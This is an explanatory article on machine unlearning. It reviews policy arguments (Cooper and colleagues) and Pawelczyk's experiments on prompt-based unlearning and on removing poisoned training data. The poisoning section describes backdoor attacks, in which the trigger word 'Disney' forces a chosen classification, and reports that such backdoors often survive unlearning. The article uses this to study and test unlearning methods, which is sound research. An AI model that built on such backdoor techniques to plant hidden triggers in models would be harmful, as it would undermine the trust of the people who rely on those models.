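The method worked less well on a more realistic task. The team applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and tested the model on WMDP. Dangerous knowledge became harder to restore, but the model scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some other methods made a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, on an amount of data equal to 0.015% of the original training corpus.

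The work by Lee and colleagues counts against the Cooper paper's forecast that unlearning won't improve much soon, at least for removing skills. It offers little for deletion requests, because the new model learns from one that trained on the unwanted data, and nobody can guarantee that those data had no influence on it. Lee and colleagues distinguish their aim from that of privacy research. It is also much easier to define what counts as Korean than to define which parts of chemistry are dangerous.

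### What counts as a reasonable effort

Cooper and colleagues offer five takeaways for researchers and policymakers:

1. Unlearning is one tool among several, alongside measures such as acceptable-use policies and licences that restrict what people do with a model.
2. Researchers should test a method against the specific law or policy it is meant to serve, because each has its own exceptions and definitions.
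3. Unlearning concerns whole systems as well as models, so anyone who builds on an open model has to add their own filters.
4. Judges and policymakers should set realistic expectations and decide what "reasonable best efforts" means in each context.
5. No method will produce a general-purpose model that can do "everything but X".

The last point borrows from the computer scientist Ed Felten, who called the same hope for computers the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". The paper gives the example of a toaster, which can't design a bioweapon but also can't do much besides make toast.

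The fourth matters most in practice. "Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think" describes a regulator who expects a company to remove specific data from a model and suppress related outputs, but who doesn't seek massive fines if an output still resembles the data. Hutson and colleagues think regulators may accept something like this, though data protection authorities haven't given definitive guidance on how complete the forgetting must be. They expect regulators to be less patient if a model still gives out someone's exact home address after the company claims to have deleted it.

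A company would also have to prove its efforts, but there is no agreed test for whether a model has forgotten something. Hutson and colleagues want regulators to ask for records of each deletion, including its filter rules. The roundtable's experts advised matching the test to the goal. A test for word-for-word copying may be appropriate for copyright, but a privacy test should check whether the model still gives out the facts in other words.

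The "reasonable best efforts" standard in the paper's example is stricter than it sounds, because it requires both removal and suppression. According to Gray and Smith, most developers were doing only suppression in mid-2025. If regulators defined reasonable efforts by what companies commonly do, a filter alone might be enough.

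## What Pawelczyk's own experiments found

Of Pawelczyk's two papers on unlearning, *In-Context Unlearning* proposes a method that works entirely through the prompt, and the data-poisoning study tests whether eight methods that change a model's parameters remove what they are meant to remove.

### Unlearning through the prompt

*In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) starts from a practical problem. A company that uses a language model hosted by someone else can send it text but can't change its parameters. Even a company with its own copy may lack the hardware to adjust billions of parameters for each deletion request.

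Their method uses in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In the paper's illustration, a model is fine-tuned on customer records, one of which gives Alice's net worth and postcode and the score "positive". If Alice asks for deletion, the company adds text to each query in three steps:

1. It starts the prompt with Alice's record, but with a randomly chosen wrong score, such as "neutral".
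2. It adds two, four or six other training records with their correct scores.
3. It adds the new query, and the model answers.

The wrong score lowers the model's confidence about Alice's record, ideally to about what it would be if the model had never trained on that record. The correct records keep the wrong score from having too large an effect. For question answering, a random answer from elsewhere in the dataset takes the place of the wrong score.

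This procedure doesn't train the model. The model's parameters stay fixed and only the prompt changes, so if the company leaves out the extra text, the model behaves as it did before. In Cooper and colleagues' scheme, this is suppression. Yoon and colleagues likewise compare such methods to external filters.

The company also has to keep Alice's record to use this method. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct a prompt from a model's outputs, which could expose her record. They suggest the method as a patch until the company can deploy an updated or retrained model. That seems sensible, but the patch could hardly satisfy a law that requires erasure.

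### Measuring forgetting by membership inference

Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on, so the simplest version of membership inference labels an example a "member" of the training data if the model's error on it is below some threshold. This is crude, because some examples are easy for any model.

*In-Context Unlearning* uses a stronger test called LiRA-Forget, which sets a separate standard for each forget set. The researchers fine-tuned ten models on different samples of the data, so that each forget set was in the training data of half of them. They applied unlearning to the models that had trained on it and compared the two groups. For a single example, the test computes

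Λ = p_unlearned(loss) / p_retrained(loss)

where the loss is the model's error on that example, and each p is how likely that error is in one of the groups. A ratio far above 1 suggests that the model once trained on the example. If unlearning is perfect, the groups look the same and the test can only guess.

The researchers set the test to wrongly flag 1% of examples that a model had never trained on, then counted how many unlearned examples it flagged. Guessing would also flag 1% of them, so a result near 1% is good for the unlearning method.

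Pawelczyk's experiments used Bloom models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters and a Llama-2 model with 7 billion. The tasks included judging film and Amazon reviews, sorting news articles and answering questions, with 25,000 training examples for each. Unlearning requests covered between 1 and 20 examples.

In the main comparison, on a Bloom model with 1.1 billion parameters, the prompt method left less trace of the deleted data than gradient ascent in 14 of 16 cases. Gradient ascent was more accurate than the prompt method when there were few deletions, but it was erratic. With 5 or 10 deletions it did worse than leaving the model unchanged, and with 20 its accuracy fell sharply.

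Results on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, were weaker:

| Deletions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.0% | 68.7% | 2.41% | 1.83% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 60.3% | 2.47% | 1.40% |

Pawelczyk and colleagues describe these results as close to the ideal of 1%. That description is generous for 5 deletions, since 1.83% is closer to the starting point than to 1%. With 10 deletions, much less of a trace remains, but the model lost almost 12 percentage points of accuracy.

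The method uses less memory than gradient ascent but makes answers slower. For one deletion on Llama-2, it needed about 30 GB of graphics memory, compared with 65 GB for gradient ascent. Each answer took 0.42 seconds with one deletion and 1.64 seconds with 20, because the prompt grows with every deletion request. A model changed by gradient ascent answered in 0.40 seconds.

Further experiments showed that the wrong label matters. Repeating the forgotten example with its correct label didn't work, and giving a wrong label to a different example worked less well. With only two correctly labeled examples in the prompt, the wrong label affected the model's output too strongly, and the forgotten example became easier to detect than if the researchers had done nothing.

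Cooper and colleagues call such in-context mechanisms "generally imprecise" without giving evidence, but Pawelczyk's experiments are consistent with that judgement. The method did well on short classification tasks with a handful of deletions, but accuracy fell on SQuAD, which is a clear case of imprecision. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju say that the method can't yet handle large deletion requests and that its use for open-ended text is unclear.

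Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, object that the experiments mainly test classification rather than knowledge, and that teaching a model to give wrong answers isn't true forgetting. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker because *In-Context Unlearning* aims to match a model that never saw the example, and its test penalises a model for being too wrong as well as too right. Takashiro and colleagues' own method has a different goal, which is to let a model withhold information depending on the query.

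Deletion is much easier if the model learned the task only from examples in the prompt. In *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*, Muresanu and colleagues (2025) delete such examples exactly and with very little computation, while performing similarly to fine-tuning. Their method can't remove anything the model learned in its original training.

### Testing removal with poisoned data

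For their data-poisoning study, Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for training data whose effects would be easy to measure. Data poisoning means altering training examples so that the model misbehaves. If someone later finds all the poisoned examples and asks for their deletion, successful unlearning should undo their effects.

The team used four kinds of poisoning:

- Targeted poisoning makes a model misclassify particular images.
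- Backdoor poisoning makes it give a chosen answer whenever a trigger word appears, in this case "Disney" in a film review.
- Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy across the board.
- Gaussian poisoning adds random noise that does no noticeable harm and serves only as a tracer.

Pawelczyk's team tested an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. For text, they used GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 25,000 film reviews. In most experiments they poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data. Each unlearning method received the full list of poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training, which the team considers generous.

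Four of the eight methods train further on the remaining data. Gradient descent continues training as before, and noisy gradient descent adds random noise to each step. The other two train only the last few layers, one by continuing their training and the other by restarting it from scratch. The fifth method is gradient ascent, and the sixth, NegGrad+, combines it with ordinary training on the remaining data. The last two are SCRUB, which trains a new copy to imitate the old model everywhere except on the forget set, and SSD, which shrinks the parameters that matter most for the forget set.

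Neel published the gradient descent approach in 2020, and Hayes and Triantafillou helped develop SCRUB. Neel therefore had little obvious reason to want the methods to fail.

### How the Gaussian test works

The researchers take a clean training example x, add random noise ξ and keep a record of the noise:

x_poisoned = x + ξ, where ξ ~ N(0, ε²I)

This means that each pixel gets its own random number, with an average of zero and a typical size of ε. For text, they add the noise to the numbers that represent the words. After training, they return to the clean example and compute the gradient g, which measures how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. They then calculate

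score = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

The numerator multiplies the gradient and the noise pixel by pixel and adds up the results. The denominator corrects for the size of the gradient and the noise. If the model carries no trace of the noise, the scores follow a standard bell curve centered on zero. Training on the noisy examples moves the average away from zero.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose an "image" has two pixels, ε is 0.5 and the noise is (0.4, −0.3). If the gradient after training is (3, −4), its length is 5, and the score is

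(3 × 0.4 + (−4) × (−0.3)) / (0.5 × 5) = 2.4 / 2.5 = 0.96

If unlearning changes the gradient to (3, 4), the top becomes 1.2 − 1.2 and the score is 0.

One score proves nothing, because a model that never saw the noise often scores 0.96 or higher by chance, so the evidence comes from the average over many examples. In one experiment with 750 poisoned images, the average (ignoring its sign) was 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 after unlearning with noisy gradient descent, so about two thirds of the trace remained. Chance alone would typically move the average only about 0.04 from zero, and fresh noise that the model had never seen gave 0.013.

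The test needs one training run and takes about half a minute for ResNet-18, whereas LiRA-Forget requires several extra models. But someone has to add the noise before training, so the test can't determine whether a company has deleted an ordinary customer's data from a finished model. It is better suited to comparing unlearning methods in a laboratory.

### Results against retraining

No method matched retraining across the different kinds of poisoning. The table gives some results for ResNet-18 with 750 poisoned images. The last column is the share of noisy images that the Gaussian test detected at a 1% false-alarm rate.

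| Model | Accuracy, indiscriminate poisoning | Noisy images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no unlearning | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% | 1.0% (expected) |
| Gradient descent | 87.7% | 2.8% |
| Last layers, continued training | 71.2% | 2.7% |
| Last layers, restarted | 49.9% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% | 1.8% |

Gradient descent restored most of the lost accuracy but left the noise trace unchanged, so a model can recover its performance while the deleted data still influences it. Gradient ascent reduced the trace, but in the indiscriminate test it left accuracy at chance level for ten classes. Noisy gradient descent came closest to removing the noise. It cut the share caught to 1.5% and left accuracy at 87.3%, compared with 89.9% for retraining. On GPT-2, the same method sometimes lowered accuracy far more.

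Targeted and backdoor poisoning also survived unlearning. The targeted attack failed from the start on about 70% of the images the team tried, so those images couldn't be used to test unlearning. The Gaussian results for GPT-2 are weak evidence because there was little for a method to remove. With 1.5% of the reviews poisoned and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the test caught only 11.9% of the noisy reviews before any unlearning.

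Pawelczyk and colleagues are too harsh on SCRUB when they write that it completely fails against indiscriminate poisoning. In their own results with 1,250 poisoned images, SCRUB raised accuracy from 69.6% to 84.2%, about three quarters of the way to the retrained model's accuracy.

The simple threshold version of membership inference missed these failures. At low false-alarm rates it could barely identify training examples even before unlearning, so almost any method seemed to pass. This casts doubt on published results that rely on the threshold test. It also weakens a claim in *In-Context Unlearning*, which concludes that its prompt method reliably removes the influence of training examples because LiRA-Forget can't detect them. LiRA-Forget is a much stronger test than a simple threshold, but the team warns in the later study that passing a membership test doesn't guarantee that no trace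 is left. The prompt method wasn't among the eight that the team tested with poisoned data.

The team offers two explanations for the failures. Poisoned examples may move a model further than ordinary ones, so undoing them takes more steps than the compute budget allows. They may also move it in a direction that further training on clean data hardly affects. Experiments supported both explanations, but only in linear and logistic regression, where each dataset has a single best model to compare against. It is less certain that they hold for a whole neural network.

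The team concludes that these methods show some promise but are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. The results support this conclusion for the methods and models they tested.

### How this relates to the Cooper paper

Pawelczyk and colleagues treat retraining as the right answer and show that less compute-intensive methods don't match its results. Cooper and colleagues argue that even a retrained model can produce unwanted outputs. Both claims can be true because poisoning is an unusually easy case for removal. The bad behaviour comes from a known list of examples, and retraining without them removes it, but nobody has a comparable list of the examples that lead a model to produce Spiderman.

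Triantafillou and colleagues point out that removing examples and removing a behaviour become the same task when the forget set contains every example of that behaviour. The poisoning experiments meet this condition, so the failures must come from the unlearning methods rather than from an incomplete forget set.

The experiments support one part of the Cooper paper's argument, that adjusting an existing model doesn't reliably achieve what retraining does. They don't test whether a model can reconstruct deleted information from other data or from a user's prompt. The 2025 version of the Cooper paper doesn't cite the poisoning study, although the study would have been useful evidence for the paper's point about approximate methods.

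Yoon and colleagues cite the study in their 2026 conference slides, next to the argument that a general skill can survive when a model merely stops giving certain answers. The study shows that influence can persist after unlearning, but it fits their argument only loosely because most of the methods tested try to undo training rather than block answers.

### Later tests and open questions

*MUBox* (2025), a framework for evaluating unlearning, also tested poisoned data on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, using mislabelled images and backdoors. After unlearning with two of the methods, the model kept its general accuracy but still gave the poisoned labels almost 100% of the time. Other methods did better, and success depended heavily on the attack's type and setting. This agrees with Pawelczyk's finding that no method works everywhere, but because *MUBox* used the same model and dataset, it doesn't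 show that the finding holds for larger models.

Earlier studies had reported better results for SSD, which removed some simpler backdoors even when given only part of the poisoned data. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger attacks. If they are right, SSD may still be useful against crude poisoning.

Other researchers have begun to use the Gaussian test. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies it to the same image model, but with a noise variance of 0.062 instead of the original 0.32. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

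It is also unclear how well poisoned data represent ordinary data. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) raises this doubt about a similar test, in which many devices train a shared model and one of them sends noisy updates. A method that removes such a conspicuous contributor may not work as well on a typical one. Pawelczyk's study could have the opposite bias. His team's own explanation is that poisoned examples are harder to remove than ordinary ones, so a method that fails on them might do better on a customer's record.

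The small scale of the experiments also limits what they show. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, and even the largest model in *In-Context Unlearning* has only about 7 billion parameters. In both papers, the language experiments remove data from fine-tuning, not from the much larger body of text used in the original training. The poisoning study also doesn't test newer approaches such as the distillation method of Lee and colleagues, so its results don't show what the best methods can do in 2026.

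### What Pawelczyk has said about unlearning

In the conclusion of the poisoning study, Pawelczyk and his five coauthors call for new algorithms that avoid full retraining and have been either properly tested or proved to work. That conclusion, which is still in the January 2026 revision, is the clearest record of his views. It is more hopeful about technical progress than the Cooper paper, whose forecast and advice to regulators reflect the views of its own authors.

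Pawelczyk lists a keynote on machine unlearning at the Huawei Tech Summit in Helsinki in January 2026, but gives no summary. On his website, he still includes unlearning as a research question, framed as balancing privacy against usefulness, but he puts more emphasis on choosing training data carefully. He warns that training indiscriminately on the whole web can lead models to repeat private information and reproduce harmful content.
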